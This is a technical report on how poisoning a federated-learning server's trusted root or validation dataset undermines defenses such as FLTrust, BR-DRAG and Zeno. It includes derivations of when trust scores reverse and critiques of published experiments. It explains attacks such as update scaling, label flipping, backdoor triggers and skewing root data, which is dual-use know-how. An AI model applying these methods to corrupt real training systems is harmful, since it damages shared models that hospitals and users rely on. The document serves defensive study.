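# Poisoning of the server's trusted dataset in federated learning defenses

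## Why a federated server keeps a trusted dataset

Federated learning is a way of training a machine learning model on data that stays with the people or organizations who hold it. Each participant, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends only the resulting changes to a central server, which combines them. The clients may be millions of phones or a handful of hospitals. Google uses the method for next-word and emoji suggestions in its Gboard keyboard, and *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024) describes production systems at Apple and Meta as well. Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, puts a typical clinical collaboration at three to six hospitals.

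The server never receives the data a client trains on, so it cannot directly check that the client trained honestly. Some defenses give the server a small trusted dataset to evaluate each client's update, though an attacker may be able to poison that dataset too.

### One round of training

*FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020), which introduced a much-studied defense of the same name, divides each round of training into three steps. First, the server sends the current model to all the clients or a sample of them. Each client then trains that model on its own data for one or more steps and subtracts the model it received from the result. The difference is the client's update, a list of numbers with one entry per model parameter. Finally, the server combines the updates into one, scales it by a learning rate and adds it to the shared model. The standard method, FedAvg, combines updates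 by averaging them, giving more weight to clients with more training examples.

A malicious client is a participant that sends updates meant to damage the shared model or plant a behavior in it. The attacker may have registered it as a fake client or taken over a genuine one. Either way, its updates can contain any values.

Suppose ten clients with equal amounts of data are training a model with a single parameter. Nine honest clients report that the parameter should rise by 1, but an attacker controls the tenth and wants it to fall by 5. The attacker sends −59, so the ten values sum to −50 and their average is −5. The attacker doesn't need to know the honest values exactly. If they are between 0.8 and 1.2, sending −59 still puts the average between −5.2 and −4.8.

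Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that if the server takes any weighted sum of the updates, a single client can make the result equal whatever the attacker chooses, even when the model has millions of parameters. (In distributed computing, a "Byzantine" participant is one that may behave arbitrarily.) Giving the client a smaller weight doesn't help, because it can send a larger update.

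### Label flipping and backdoors

An attacker can also poison the training data without changing the training procedure. Label flipping gives examples wrong labels and leaves their content unchanged. In the version that Cao and colleagues tested on handwritten digits, a 0 gets the label 9, a 1 gets the label 8, and so on. A model trained on enough of these examples gets worse in general, and measuring its accuracy will show this.

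A backdoor is harder to see. The attacker adds a trigger to some training examples and gives them a label of the attacker's choosing. The model learns to produce that label when the trigger is present and handles other inputs normally. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that mistakes a stop sign with a particular sticker for a speed limit sign. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) showed that one malicious participant can plant a backdoor in a federated model in a single round.

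Averaging dilutes each client's update, so the attacker usually multiplies the poisoned one by a large factor, much as in the −59 example. When Cao and colleagues ran this attack against FedAvg on handwritten digits, the final model misclassified only 2 percent of ordinary test images but assigned the attacker's label to every image with the trigger.

Neither technique requires a client. Someone who can alter the server's own data can flip labels or insert triggers there instead.

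### Where comparing clients breaks down

An obvious fix is to replace the average with a rule that limits the effect of outliers. In the ten-client example, the median is 1 whatever the tenth client sends. A trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values before averaging the rest. Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, keeps the update that lies closest to its nearest neighbors. They had first considered choosing the update closest to all the others, but two colluding clients can defeat that rule. One sends an extreme update that shifts the center of the group, and the other sends an update exactly at that center, which the rule then selects.

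These rules all need the honest clients to outnumber the malicious ones. If six of ten clients are malicious and report the same value, that value is the median. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (2022) proves that no rule can give a guarantee when exactly half the clients are malicious. In the proof, half the clients report −1 and half report +1. Either half could be the honest one, so a guaranteed answer would have to be close to both −1 and +1.

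In experiments, these aggregation rules fail even when well under half of the clients are malicious. Cao and colleagues simulated 100 clients training on images of handwritten digits, with 20 of them malicious, and optimized the malicious updates against the rule in use. The error rate rose from 10 to 91 percent with Krum, from 6 to 43 percent with the median, and from 6 to 23 percent with the trimmed mean. The simulated attacker could see every honest client's data and updates, which most real attackers could not.

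Honest clients can also disagree with one another. Severe differences in their data can look like an attack, as *ProDiGy* (2025) notes, and can degrade the model even when no client is malicious. *Robust Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) derives a limit on the share of malicious clients from this problem. The argument considers a few clients whose updates pull the model toward a point far from where the other clients' updates lead. Those few may be attackers, or they may be honest clients with unusual data while the attackers hide among the rest. The server receives the same updates in both cases, and any model that suits one case does badly in the other. The malicious share must therefore stay below 1/(2 + B²), where B measures how fast the honest clients' disagreement grows as their average gradient (the direction and size of the change that training calls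 for) gets larger. The limit is one half when B is 0 and falls to one third when B is 1.

Malkani measured the harm done by robust aggregation rules on real hospital data when every client was honest. In a heart disease dataset from four hospitals, the most distant updates came from the smallest, a Swiss hospital with 30 training patients, and the unweighted robust rules gave it between half and two thirds of its normal influence. On skin-lesion images from six centers, the median instead reduced the influence of the largest center, and accuracy averaged over lesion types fell from 49.6 to 44.3 percent. Krum needs at least five clients to tolerate one attacker, so the four-hospital network couldn't use it.

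The same experiments also offer some support for client comparison. Centered clipping, which limits how far any update can pull the result from a reference point, barely reduced accuracy when every client was honest. When the largest skin-lesion center turned malicious, the unweighted rules lost accuracy mostly because they no longer had its honest data. The attack itself lowered their accuracy by at most about 4 points. But one attacker among six clients is a fairly mild test, and the case for another kind of defense is strongest where there may be many attackers.

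### What the server does with trusted data

Cao and colleagues attribute the failures to a single cause: any client could be malicious, so the server has no reliable reference for judging them. A trusted dataset provides one. Updates then have to agree with the server's examples, so malicious clients gain much less from agreeing with each other. Of the 17 defenses whose requirements Zhang and colleagues tabulate, all but FLTrust need the share of malicious clients to stay below some limit, which is half at most.

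The server can train on its trusted dataset as if it were another client, then give more weight to client updates that point in the same direction as its own. FLTrust does this with a trust score, and a dataset used this way is called a root dataset.

The server can also test the clients' models by running each one on trusted examples, called a validation dataset, and measuring its accuracy or its loss (the number that training is meant to reduce). *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025) proposes a defense in which the server splits the clients into a low-loss and a high-loss group in every round and averages only the low-loss group's models. The defense needs an honest server with trustworthy data and at least one honest client.

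Finally, the server can use its data to train a model directly. It may pretrain the model before any client joins, or transfer knowledge between models, for instance by having the clients' models label a shared set of examples and training another model to reproduce those labels. These examples are often a proxy dataset, which is public or generated data that stands in for the clients' private data. A server can also use the same data for more than one purpose. In *Federated Art Chase* (2026), a provider first trains on its own clean images, then keeps 1,000 of them as the root dataset for the federated stage. If someone had poisoned that collection, the poison could affect the model through both pretraining and the trust scores.

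The approach performs well when the trusted data is clean. In Cao and colleagues' main tests, FLTrust had 100 root examples and 20 percent of clients were malicious. Attacks on general accuracy left its error rate at most 4 points above that of FedAvg with no attacker, and backdoors worked on at most 3 percent of triggered inputs. Under attacks designed to beat it, FLTrust still came close to attack-free FedAvg with 40 to 60 percent malicious clients, depending on the dataset. The clients are still necessary, because a model trained on the 100 root examples alone misread 21 percent of the digits, compared with 5 percent for FLTrust.

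Trusted data probably helps less when clients' data differ widely. A hospital whose patients differ from the server's examples can still score badly, and *A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity* (2025) lists defenses that use a clean server dataset among the methods for clients with similar data.

### The purity assumption

Cao and colleagues write, "We require the root dataset to be clean from poisoning." They also say that such a dataset is cheap to collect. They tested root datasets of 50 to 500 examples and found that 100 were enough, with only slight gains beyond that. A company can ask its employees for that many examples or hire people to label them. According to Cao and colleagues, Google enlists employees to type with Gboard for this purpose, and a digit-recognition service could pay workers to label digits.

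The trusted dataset doesn't have to match the clients' data closely. In one of the digit tests, 40 percent of the trusted examples were of a single digit, rather than an even 10 percent, and FLTrust's error rate under attack was still at most 8 percent.

FLTrust's mathematical guarantee also depends on clean data. It bounds the distance between the trained model and the best possible one for any number of malicious clients, and the bound tightens as the root dataset grows. One assumption is that the root examples are drawn independently from the same distribution as the clients' training data. Poisoned examples violate this assumption, so the guarantee doesn't cover them.

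In a short passage on limitations, Cao and colleagues acknowledge that FLTrust "may not be robust against poisoned root dataset". The dataset could be poisoned if the provider collects it from the internet or if an insider tampers with it. They respond that the dataset is small enough for the provider's employees to generate and label the examples by hand. This avoids poisoned data from the internet but does much less to prevent insider tampering, since employees would be making the dataset. It also assumes that whoever checks the examples would recognize a poisoned one. They did not test FLTrust with a poisoned root dataset.

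How easily a server can get clean data also depends on who runs it. *Federated Art Chase* calls the assumption of a clean dataset inexpensive because its provider already owns clean images. *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (2026), which deals with banks and hospitals, calls the assumption "not always realistic" in regulated settings that span several institutions. An operator who can't produce the data in-house has to get it from sources such as volunteers, public datasets or the web, and outsiders can tamper with data from any of these.

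### Three attackers

The harm that a poisoned trusted dataset can do depends on what else the attacker controls.

A client-only attacker controls some of the clients but none of the trusted data. Cao and colleagues assume this attacker, who may know everything about the training process but does not compromise the server. FLTrust achieved its good results against this attacker.

A data-only attacker controls some of the trusted examples and no clients. The attacker might be a volunteer who donates mislabeled pictures, or someone who edits a web page that the server later downloads. Every client is honest, but the server judges their updates using partly poisoned data and may discount good ones. If the server also pretrains on the data, the model can learn directly from the poisoned examples.

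A combined attacker controls some of the clients and some of the examples in the server's trusted dataset. The malicious clients send updates that agree with the corrupted examples, and the check that should exclude these updates may then favor them.

A basic measure of a data-only or combined attacker's strength is the corruption share, the fraction of the trusted dataset that the attacker controls. In a root dataset of 100 examples, a corruption share of 5 percent means the attacker controls five examples.

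## How corrupted root data reverses trust scores

If enough of FLTrust's root dataset is corrupt, the server's update points in the wrong direction. Honest clients then get trust scores of zero, and malicious clients whose updates point in that same wrong direction get high ones. This takes less corruption as the model gets better.

### The scoring rule

The server trains the model on random batches of root examples, as a client does on its own data, and the resulting change to the model is the server update, g₀. After each client i sends its update, gᵢ, the server combines the updates in four steps.

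1. It computes the cosine similarity between each client's update and its own, cᵢ = (gᵢ · g₀) / (‖gᵢ‖ ‖g₀‖). The dot product on top multiplies matching entries and adds up the results, and ‖g‖ is the length of g. The cosine is 1 for two updates in the same direction, 0 for updates at right angles and −1 for opposite ones.
2. It sets negative cosines to zero. The result is the trust score, TSᵢ = max(0, cᵢ).
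3. It rescales each client's update to the length of the server update: ḡᵢ = (‖g₀‖ / ‖gᵢ‖) gᵢ.
4. It averages the rescaled updates, weighted by trust score: g = Σ TSᵢ ḡᵢ / Σ TSᵢ.

The shared model then moves by αg, where α is the learning rate.

In an example with two model parameters, the server's update is (1, 0), client A sends (2, 0), client B sends (3, 4), and a malicious client C sends (−10, 0). Their cosines with the server's update are 1, 0.6 and −1, so C scores zero and is excluded from the average, however long its update is. Rescaling the other two updates to the length of the server's gives (1, 0) for A and (0.6, 0.8) for B, and their average, weighted by score, is (0.85, 0.30).

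Cao and colleagues tested the rule without steps 2 and 3, using handwritten digits spread unevenly among the clients. Without the clipping at zero, the error rate rose from 5 to 28 percent with no attacker, and to at least 90 percent under every attack. Without the rescaling, most attacks still failed, but the backdoor attack that multiplies its updates raised the error rate to 94 percent. A version that shortened long updates but left short ones unchanged did almost as well as the full rule.

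### What the root data controls

If the server update in the example is (−1, 0) instead, and the clients send the same updates as before, A and B score zero, C scores 1, and the shared model moves by (−1, 0).

The root data also determines how far the model moves. Every client update is rescaled to the length of the server update, so their average can't be longer than that. Shortening the server update from (1, 0) to (0.1, 0) would shrink the result from (0.85, 0.30) to (0.085, 0.03) without changing any trust score. Training would therefore slow down if good and bad examples in the root dataset nearly canceled each other out. If the root data instead produced very long server updates, every step would be longer, including the part that comes from malicious clients.

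For a model of any size, the formulas above imply that the part of g lying along the server update equals Σcᵢ² / Σcᵢ times g₀, where the sums run over the clients with positive scores. (In the first example, the multiplier is 1.36 / 1.6, or 0.85.) This multiplier is positive whenever at least one client has a positive score, so the model then moves partly in the server update's direction, even if that direction is wrong.

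Cao and colleagues need clean root data for one particular step in proving their convergence theorem, the guarantee described earlier. They compare the combined update g with the true gradient ∇F, which describes how the loss changes over the whole distribution of data the model should learn. (They reverse the sign of all updates in the proof, so that a perfect update equals the gradient.) They first show that

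‖g − ∇F‖ ≤ 3‖g₀ − ∇F‖ + 2‖∇F‖.

The first step of the proof uses only the clipping and the rescaling, so it needs no assumption about the clients. The second step shows that the server update's own error, ‖g₀ − ∇F‖, is probably small when the root dataset is large. This step requires the root examples to be drawn independently from the true distribution. If an attacker controls a tenth of the examples, the server update estimates the gradient of a mixture of clean and poisoned data. Collecting more examples with the same share of corruption makes that estimate more precise but doesn't remove the error caused by the poisoned data.

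The theorem has a further problem that is unrelated to poisoning and shows up when one checks the algebra. In the bound, the distance to the best model is multiplied in every round by

√(1 − μ²/4L²) + 24αΔ₂ + 2αL.

Here μ and L are lower and upper limits on the curvature of the loss, and Δ₂ is a positive sampling error. The model provably approaches the best one only if this factor is below 1. But the proof sets the learning rate α to μ/(2L²), which makes the last term μ/L, and the first and last terms then add up to more than 1. With μ/L = 0.5, for example, they add up to about 0.97 + 0.5 = 1.47. No other learning rate fixes this, because for a general α the first term becomes √(1 + α²L² − αμ), which is at least 1 − αL, so the total is at least 1 + αL. The theorem as proved therefore doesn't establish that FLTrust converges even with clean root data, and the evidence for the defense is experimental.

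### Reversal in a model with one parameter

Applying FLTrust's formulas to a very small textbook model shows exactly when the server update reverses. This calculation is original to this report, not a published result.

Suppose there are two classes, and each example has one feature, equal to +1 in the first class and −1 in the second. A logistic model with the single parameter w gives the right class a probability of q = 1 / (1 + e^(−w)), which is the same for every example. Training changes w to raise the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each example's label. For a correctly labeled example, this is log q, and its slope with respect to w is 1 − q, so the example increases w. For an example with a flipped label, it is log(1 − q), and the slope is −q, so the example decreases w.

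As training makes the model more accurate, each correct label changes it less and each wrong label changes it more, because a wrong label then produces a larger error and so a larger correction.

With n root examples and a corruption share of p, the net pull is

n[(1 − p)(1 − q) − pq] = n(1 − p − q).

It becomes negative when p is greater than 1 − q. The table shows the calculation for 100 root examples, ten of them flipped. A "reversed update" is a malicious client's update that points in the opposite direction to the honest clients' updates.

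| Probability of the right class (q) | Pull of 90 clean examples | Push of 10 flipped examples | Net pull | Honest client's score | Score of a reversed update |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 45 | 5 | +40 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 18 | 8 | +10 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 9 | 0 | undefined | undefined |
| 0.95 | 4.5 | 9.5 | −5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.9 | 9.9 | −9 | 0 | 1 |

The honest clients' data is clean, so their updates always increase the model's only parameter. With one parameter, the cosine can only be 1 or −1, so the scores flip all at once. Reversing them takes more than five flipped examples in 100 at q = 0.95, but only two at q = 0.99.

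Reversed scores do little damage in this model. If malicious clients take over at q = 0.95, they drive w down. Once q falls below 0.90, the server update points up again, the honest clients regain their scores, and q rises. The steps also get shorter near 0.90 because the server update shrinks toward zero. The model's confidence settles near 1 − p, or 90 percent. A model that gives the right class a probability of 0.90 still picks it every time, so an operator who looked only at accuracy would not notice the problem. Accuracy collapses only if more than half of the root examples have flipped labels, because q then settles below 0.5.

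Even with no malicious clients, training would stop at about the same point, because once q passed 0.90, every client would score zero and the server would have no usable update to average.

In practice the reversal would be less clear-cut, because the server doesn't use the whole root dataset in every round. In Cao and colleagues' digit tests, it drew a batch of 32 from the 100 root examples. With ten flipped examples in the root dataset, a batch contains 3.2 of them on average. At q = 0.85 the full root dataset would still give the right direction, but a batch with five or more flipped examples would not. This would happen in about 18 percent of rounds if the server samples without replacement. Malicious clients could exploit those rounds well before the full root dataset gave the wrong direction.

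### Models with many parameters

The forces in a real model don't all lie along one line, so an honest client's score can fall gradually.

Let C be the length of the average pull from the clean root examples and D the length of the average pull from the poisoned ones. Let k measure how directly they oppose each other, from 0 at right angles to 1 for exact opposites. An honest client whose update points the same way as the clean examples scores zero when

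p / (1 − p) ≥ C / (kD).

In the one-parameter model, C is 1 − q, D is q and k is 1, which gives the earlier threshold. In the general case too, C shrinks as the model learns the clean data, so reversal takes less poison. But if k is close to zero, no realistic amount of poison reverses the scores.

Poison can still help an attacker when k is zero, even though the trust scores don't reverse. If the clean pull of 4.5 and the poisoned pull of 9.5 from the table at q = 0.95 are at right angles, the server update has a length of about 10.5. An honest client then scores 4.5 / 10.5, or 0.43, and a client that pushes purely in the poisoned direction scores 0.90. If two clients in ten are malicious, they get 35 percent of the total weight instead of 20 percent.

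FLTrust divides each client's trust score by the sum of all the scores, so a client's weight depends on its score relative to the others. If corruption halved every score, the weights would stay the same.

The effect also depends on which examples are poisoned. Suppose a root dataset of 100 digits has ten of each, and an attacker relabels all ten sevens as ones. This corrupts 10 percent of the dataset but all of its sevens. The other 90 examples keep honest clients' trust scores positive for much of training. However, a malicious client that labels sevens as ones and everything else correctly would match the server update better than an honest client does. Because each update gets a single trust score, the server can't accept what the malicious client has learned about the other digits while rejecting what it has learned about sevens.

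*Federated Art Chase*, an FLTrust implementation written for a summer school in October 2026, measured trust scores for ten clients as they retrained the 12,810-parameter last layer of a sketch-recognition model. With clean root data, honest clients averaged between 0.38 and 0.43, well below the maximum of 1. Malicious clients averaged between 0.16 and 0.29, and no client scored zero in any round.

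The malicious clients' trust scores stayed positive because most of each client's data was clean. In the backdoor tests, a malicious client added the trigger to 20 percent of its training images and labeled them as donuts. The rest of its data still trained the model to recognize sketches. When all ten clients did this, their average score was 0.25. The backdoor worked on 50 percent of triggered images, compared with 55 percent under plain averaging.

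The cosine between two updates is the same whichever one comes from the server, so these figures also allow a rough guess about a poisoned root dataset. In the test with three malicious clients, honest clients averaged 0.42 and backdoored ones 0.22, which gave the attackers 18 percent of the total weight. If the server's images had contained the same backdoor in the same proportion, the honest clients would have been the ones that differed from the server, and the two scores would have roughly swapped. The three malicious clients would then have had about 45 percent of the weight. Nobody ran this experiment, and the server's images differed from those of the clients, which had sketches that were hard for the model. But the estimate suggests that a root dataset with 20 percent backdoored images would make FLTrust favor attackers without bringing any honest score to zero.

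### When the server update enters the model

Standard FLTrust uses the server update to set clients' trust scores and the length of their updates but doesn't add it to the model, which limits what an attacker who controls only the root data can do. If every client is honest, the combined update is still a weighted average of honest updates, however bad the root data is. The attacker can give some honest clients too much weight, change the length of the steps or stall training, but can't directly insert a backdoor through the root data, because no client has learned it. An attacker who also controls clients can submit the backdoor through them and use the root data to get those clients' updates accepted.

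In some variants, corrupted root data can affect the global model directly. Cao and colleagues tested one that averages the server's update with the clients' updates and gives it a trust score of 1. Even with clean root data, it performed worse than the standard version. Its error rate on digit recognition was 7 percent instead of 5 with no attacker, and 94 percent instead of 6 under an attack optimized against FLTrust. They attribute the weaker results to the small root dataset, which takes influence away from honest clients. If ten honest clients score 0.38 each, as in *Federated Art Chase*, a server update that scores 1 has about 21 percent of the total weight.

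Corrupted root data can also do harm when every trust score is zero. FLTrust's formula then divides zero by zero, so the programmer has to choose what the server does. In *Federated Art Chase*, the server applies its own update. This never happened in that paper's tests, where the root data was clean and every client always had a positive score. With corrupted root data, it would happen exactly when the server's update opposed every client's. In the one-parameter model at q = 0.95, a server with only honest clients would discard all their updates and apply its own reversed one, so skipping the round would be safer.

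BR-DRAG, a newer defense that also uses a root dataset, mixes in the server update by design. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning*, object that FLTrust throws away honest updates when a client's data is unusual. Their method corrects such updates instead. The server rescales each client's update to the length of its own, as in FLTrust, and then replaces it with

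vᵢ = (1 − λᵢ) ḡᵢ + λᵢ g₀, where λᵢ = c(1 − cᵢ).

Here cᵢ is the client's cosine similarity with the server update, and the constant c, set to 0.5 in the tests, controls the strength of the correction. With c at 0.5, an update that points in the same direction as the server's stays unchanged. An update at right angles to the server's becomes an equal mix of the two, and one that points the opposite way becomes a copy of the server update. The server then takes a plain average of the results.

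BR-DRAG's correction turns a directly opposed malicious update into a useful one when the root data is clean, but reversed root data makes it replace honest updates with harmful ones. In the one-parameter model at q = 0.95, it would replace every honest client's update with the server's, and the model would move backward even with no malicious clients. When the server update is not fully reversed, some of it is still mixed into honest updates. For example, an honest client with a cosine of 0.4 has a λ of 0.3, so 30 percent of its corrected update comes from the root data.

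Xiao and colleagues also prove a convergence result that holds for any proportion of malicious clients in a round. They assume that the average of the honest updates, with weights that depend on their lengths, doesn't point against the server update. In simulations on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 categories, this assumption held in every round. But they had vetted the root data, and in the one-parameter model the assumption fails once the corruption share exceeds 1 − q.

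### Tests with corrupted root data

The same researchers measured what happens when some of the root data is corrupted. They simulated 40 clients, ten of which took part in each round, and started with a root dataset of 3,000 images. They then mixed in corrupted data at 0, 2.5, 5, 7.5 and 10 percent, which would be about 300 images at the highest level. The dataset is given as CIFAR-100 in the text but as CIFAR-10, which has only ten categories, in the caption of the results figure.

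Accuracy fell as more of the root data was corrupted. BR-DRAG stayed more accurate than FLTrust throughout, and Xiao and colleagues report that with 5 percent corruption it was about as accurate as FLTrust with clean root data. They attribute this to BR-DRAG's correction rule, which suppresses the part of each client update that diverges from the server's update. The rule explains resistance to malicious clients more easily than resistance to bad root data, since it pulls client updates toward the server's update, including its errors.

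The test provides little evidence about deliberate attacks on the root dataset. It corrupted the data with "noise injection", which elsewhere in the paper means that a malicious client multiplies its update by a random number. The paper doesn't explain how this was applied to images, though it mentions noisy labels as an example of contamination. Random errors partly cancel out, while an attacker can choose flipped labels that all push training in the same direction.

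The comparison with FLTrust is also hard to interpret. Standard FLTrust keeps the direction of each client's update and rescales it to the length of the server's update, whereas the formula that Xiao and colleagues give for their baseline keeps the client's length and uses the server's direction. A baseline built on that formula would discard most of what the clients had learned and depend more heavily on the root data. The paper describes the standard rule correctly elsewhere, so the error may be in the written formula and not in the code.

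On both image datasets, BR-DRAG also outperformed a variant that replaced its correction with a trust score that keeps the client's direction. This comparison used vetted root data and malicious clients that reversed their updates. But the variant divides by the number of clients, whereas FLTrust divides by the sum of their scores. With typical scores of 0.4, the variant would move the model less than half as far in each round, which could account for some of the gap.

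These tests covered only mild corruption, not heavily flipped labels, so the evidence for full reversal is the derivation above. A simple way to test it directly would be to flip 10, 20 and 40 percent of the labels in FLTrust's root dataset and record the trust scores of honest and malicious clients in each round. If the derivation is correct, honest clients' scores would start out almost normal and fall later in training.

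### Root datasets skewed toward one class

Better evidence exists for root data that is correctly labeled but unrepresentative. Cao and colleagues built root datasets of 100 correctly labeled examples and varied the share that came from a single class. FLTrust performed fairly well when that share was 40 percent, as the earlier digit result suggested. The table shows the results for larger shares. Each cell gives the error rate in percent with no attacker, then the rate when 20 percent of clients sent updates optimized against FLTrust.

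| Task | 40% from one class | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digits, spread evenly among clients | 4 / 8 | 5 / 12 | 5 / 90 | 34 / 90 |
| Digits, spread unevenly | 6 / 8 | 8 / 13 | 11 / 90 | 80 / 90 |
| Clothing images | 12 / 16 | 15 / 90 | 16 / 90 | 90 / 90 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 18 / 27 | 21 / 68 | 90 / 90 | 90 / 90 |
| Activity from phone sensors | 6 / 6 | 6 / 9 | 7 / 48 | 48 / 48 |
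| Tissue images | 11 / 14 | 13 / 89 | 13 / 89 | 89 / 89 |

An error rate of 90 percent on a task with ten classes is no better than guessing. The most worrying results are those where the error rate is low when every client is honest but high under attack. With 60 percent of the root examples from one class, the clothing model had an error rate of 15 percent when every client was honest, only 4 points above its rate with a balanced root dataset, but 90 percent under attack. An operator who tested this system without attackers would have had little reason to suspect the root data.

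The likely reason is that honest clients can train a good model even with badly set weights, as long as no attacker exploits those weights. A root dataset of mostly sneaker images produces a server update that mostly improves sneaker recognition. Honest updates cover all kinds of clothing, so they match the server update only weakly. A malicious client then needs only a modest match to get a similar trust score.

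Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026), in *XFED*, found a more gradual decline. They used a 100-class dataset of customers' purchases, with 100 root examples and 100 clients, a fifth of them malicious. Each malicious client worked without contacting the others and shifted its honest update backward by an amount estimated from recent changes in the shared model. FLTrust was the most consistent of the defenses they tested against this attack and others. They recommend it where a server can collect a small trusted dataset, but warn that it is very sensitive to the mix of classes in that dataset.

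| Share of root examples from one class | Accuracy with no attack (%) | Accuracy lost to the attack (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 73.9 | 8.8 |
| 30% | 71.5 | 10.0 |
| 50% | 68.5 | 10.3 |
| 70% | 61.9 | 14.8 |
| 90% | 60.2 | 17.1 |

Accuracy under attack fell from about 65 to 43 percent between the first row and the last. The root data is unbalanced even in the first row. Mouri and colleagues chose 10 percent as the setting at which every class contributes equally, which is true for ten classes but not for 100. Ten examples of one class leave 90 for the other 99, so at least nine classes have no root example. In the last row at least 89 classes have none, but the model still reached 60 percent accuracy without an attack, evidently because it learned mostly from the clients.

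The attack probably explains much of the difference from the earlier results. The malicious clients in *XFED* didn't know which defense the server used, whereas Cao and colleagues simulated an attacker who knew everything, including the server update.

Xiao and colleagues tested a different kind of gap by removing three classes from the root dataset. BR-DRAG lost accuracy because its correction pulled every client toward an update computed without those classes. They report that it still beat FLTrust with a complete root dataset, although the doubts about their baseline apply here too.

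Every label in the skewed datasets was correct, so these results can't replace a test with flipped labels. In the one-parameter model, correct labels always move the parameter in the right direction, so no amount of skew could reverse the server update. In a larger model, skew can lower the scores of clients whose data comes mainly from the missing classes, but flipped labels train the model to give wrong answers. Ten flipped examples in 100 could therefore do more harm than ten surplus examples from one class.

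An attacker who contributes to a root dataset could still skew it on purpose by submitting dozens of genuine, correctly labeled examples of a single class. A reviewer who checked the examples one at a time would find nothing wrong.

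## How corrupted validation data misranks updates

FLTrust compares the directions of updates. In other defenses, the server applies each update to the model, tests the result on a validation dataset and favors the updates that perform best. Poisoned validation examples change which updates score well. If they raise the scores of backdoored updates, poisoning about one example in a hundred can be enough to rank a malicious update above an honest one.

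### Scoring an update by the loss it removes

Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Zeno*, score an update u by how much it lowers the loss, minus a penalty for its size:

Score(u) = f(x) − f(x − γu) − ρ‖u‖²

Here x is the current model, γ is the learning rate, f is the average loss on a few validation examples, and ρ is a small constant. Clients in this scheme send gradients, which point toward higher loss, so the server subtracts them. If an update of length 10 lowers the loss from 0.80 to 0.70 and ρ is 0.0005, the value in the experiments, the penalty is 0.05 and the score is 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.05. An update ten times as long would have a penalty of 5.

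In Zeno, the server ranks the updates by score, drops the b lowest and averages the rest. If b is at least the number of malicious clients, each remaining update scores at least as well as the honest update of the same rank. In tests on CIFAR-10 photographs with 20 clients, 12 of them malicious, Zeno was the only rule that converged in every experiment.

The proof assumes that the expected loss on the validation sample equals the loss over all the data the model should learn. If an attacker controls a share p of the examples, the expected loss becomes (1 − p)F + pG, where F is the true loss and G is the loss on the poisoned examples. The server then ranks updates by how much they reduce this mixed loss. Validation examples can affect every part of the score except the penalty.

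### Scoring an update by leaving it out

Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, measure each client's effect on the combined model instead. The server combines the updates twice for every client, once with that client's update and once without it. Error-based rejection compares the two models' error rates on the validation dataset and removes the c clients whose inclusion raises the error most. Loss-based rejection does the same with the loss. Both methods require the server to know c, an upper limit on the number of malicious clients.

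The tests of the rules used 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, and 100 validation images of handwritten digits. The table gives error rates in percent. The Krum row uses an attack optimized against Krum, and the other two rows use one optimized against the trimmed mean.

| Aggregation rule | No attack | Attack, no rejection | Error-based | Loss-based | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
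| Krum | 14 | 72 | 62 | 58 | 48 |
| Trimmed mean | 12 | 23 | 21 | 12 | 12 |
| Median | 13 | 19 | 25 | 13 | 14 |

Loss-based rejection did better than rejection based on error rate, probably because error rates are so coarse. On 100 examples, the error rate moves in steps of one percentage point, and leaving out one of 100 clients seldom changes any prediction, so many clients tie. Neither rule protected Krum, which selects a single update. If the server leaves out one malicious client, Krum may pick another with a nearly identical update, and the measured effect of each is then close to zero.

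Corrupted data changes the ranking here too. Because the server removes a fixed number of clients, every malicious update that escapes removal causes an honest one to be removed instead. Valadi, Qiu and colleagues (2023) object in *FedVal* that nobody can know the number of malicious clients in advance. Their defense weights updates by validation performance, and they report that it can work with only 10 validation examples per class. With ten classes, a single poisoned example would be 1 percent of that dataset and 10 percent of its class.

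### Clustering clients by loss

The loss-clustering defense introduced earlier, which averages only a low-loss group of models, doesn't require knowing how many clients are malicious. The server uses 2-means clustering to split the losses into two groups around two centers, starting from the lowest and highest losses.

Kritharakis and colleagues tested the defense with ten clients holding similar data, five of which turned malicious in round 15 of 50. When those clients flipped labels, accuracy on handwritten digits was 98.4 percent with the defense and 36.7 percent with plain averaging. On CIFAR-10, accuracy with the defense was 64.9 percent, about 2 points lower than with no attack. They did not test backdoors.

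Their argument for robustness depends on δ, the largest gap between the loss on the server's data and the true loss. In the simplest case, where the server keeps only the best-scoring model, that model's true loss is at most 2δ above the honest clients' average. δ shrinks as a clean dataset grows, but if a constant share of the data is poisoned, adding more data doesn't close the gap. Suppose an honest model has a loss of 0.1 on clean examples but gives the attacker's label a probability of only 0.001 on triggered ones, for a loss of 6.9. If 5 percent of the examples carry the trigger, the server's estimate of the model's loss is off by 0.34. With δ at 0.34, the guarantee allows an excess loss of 0.68, nearly seven times the honest model's loss on clean data.

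Poisoned validation data can also do more damage when the server clusters clients by loss than when it ranks them and applies a fixed cutoff, because it can move every honest client into the high-loss group. The server then discards them all.

*FedGreed* (Kritharakis, Makris and colleagues, 2025), a related method from much the same group, avoids the fixed split. It starts with the model that has the lowest validation loss and averages in the next-best models one at a time, stopping when the loss no longer falls. The researchers argue that a malicious model ranked first can do little damage, since it performs better on the trusted data than at least one honest model. The argument is reasonable for general accuracy, but a backdoor does its damage on inputs that a clean validation dataset doesn't contain.

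### What clean validation data misses

If no validation example carries the trigger, an update that plants a backdoor can score about as well as a benign one. It may slightly reduce the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs, but a small dataset can't measure a small drop reliably. On 95 clean examples, a one-point difference in accuracy is less than one correct prediction.

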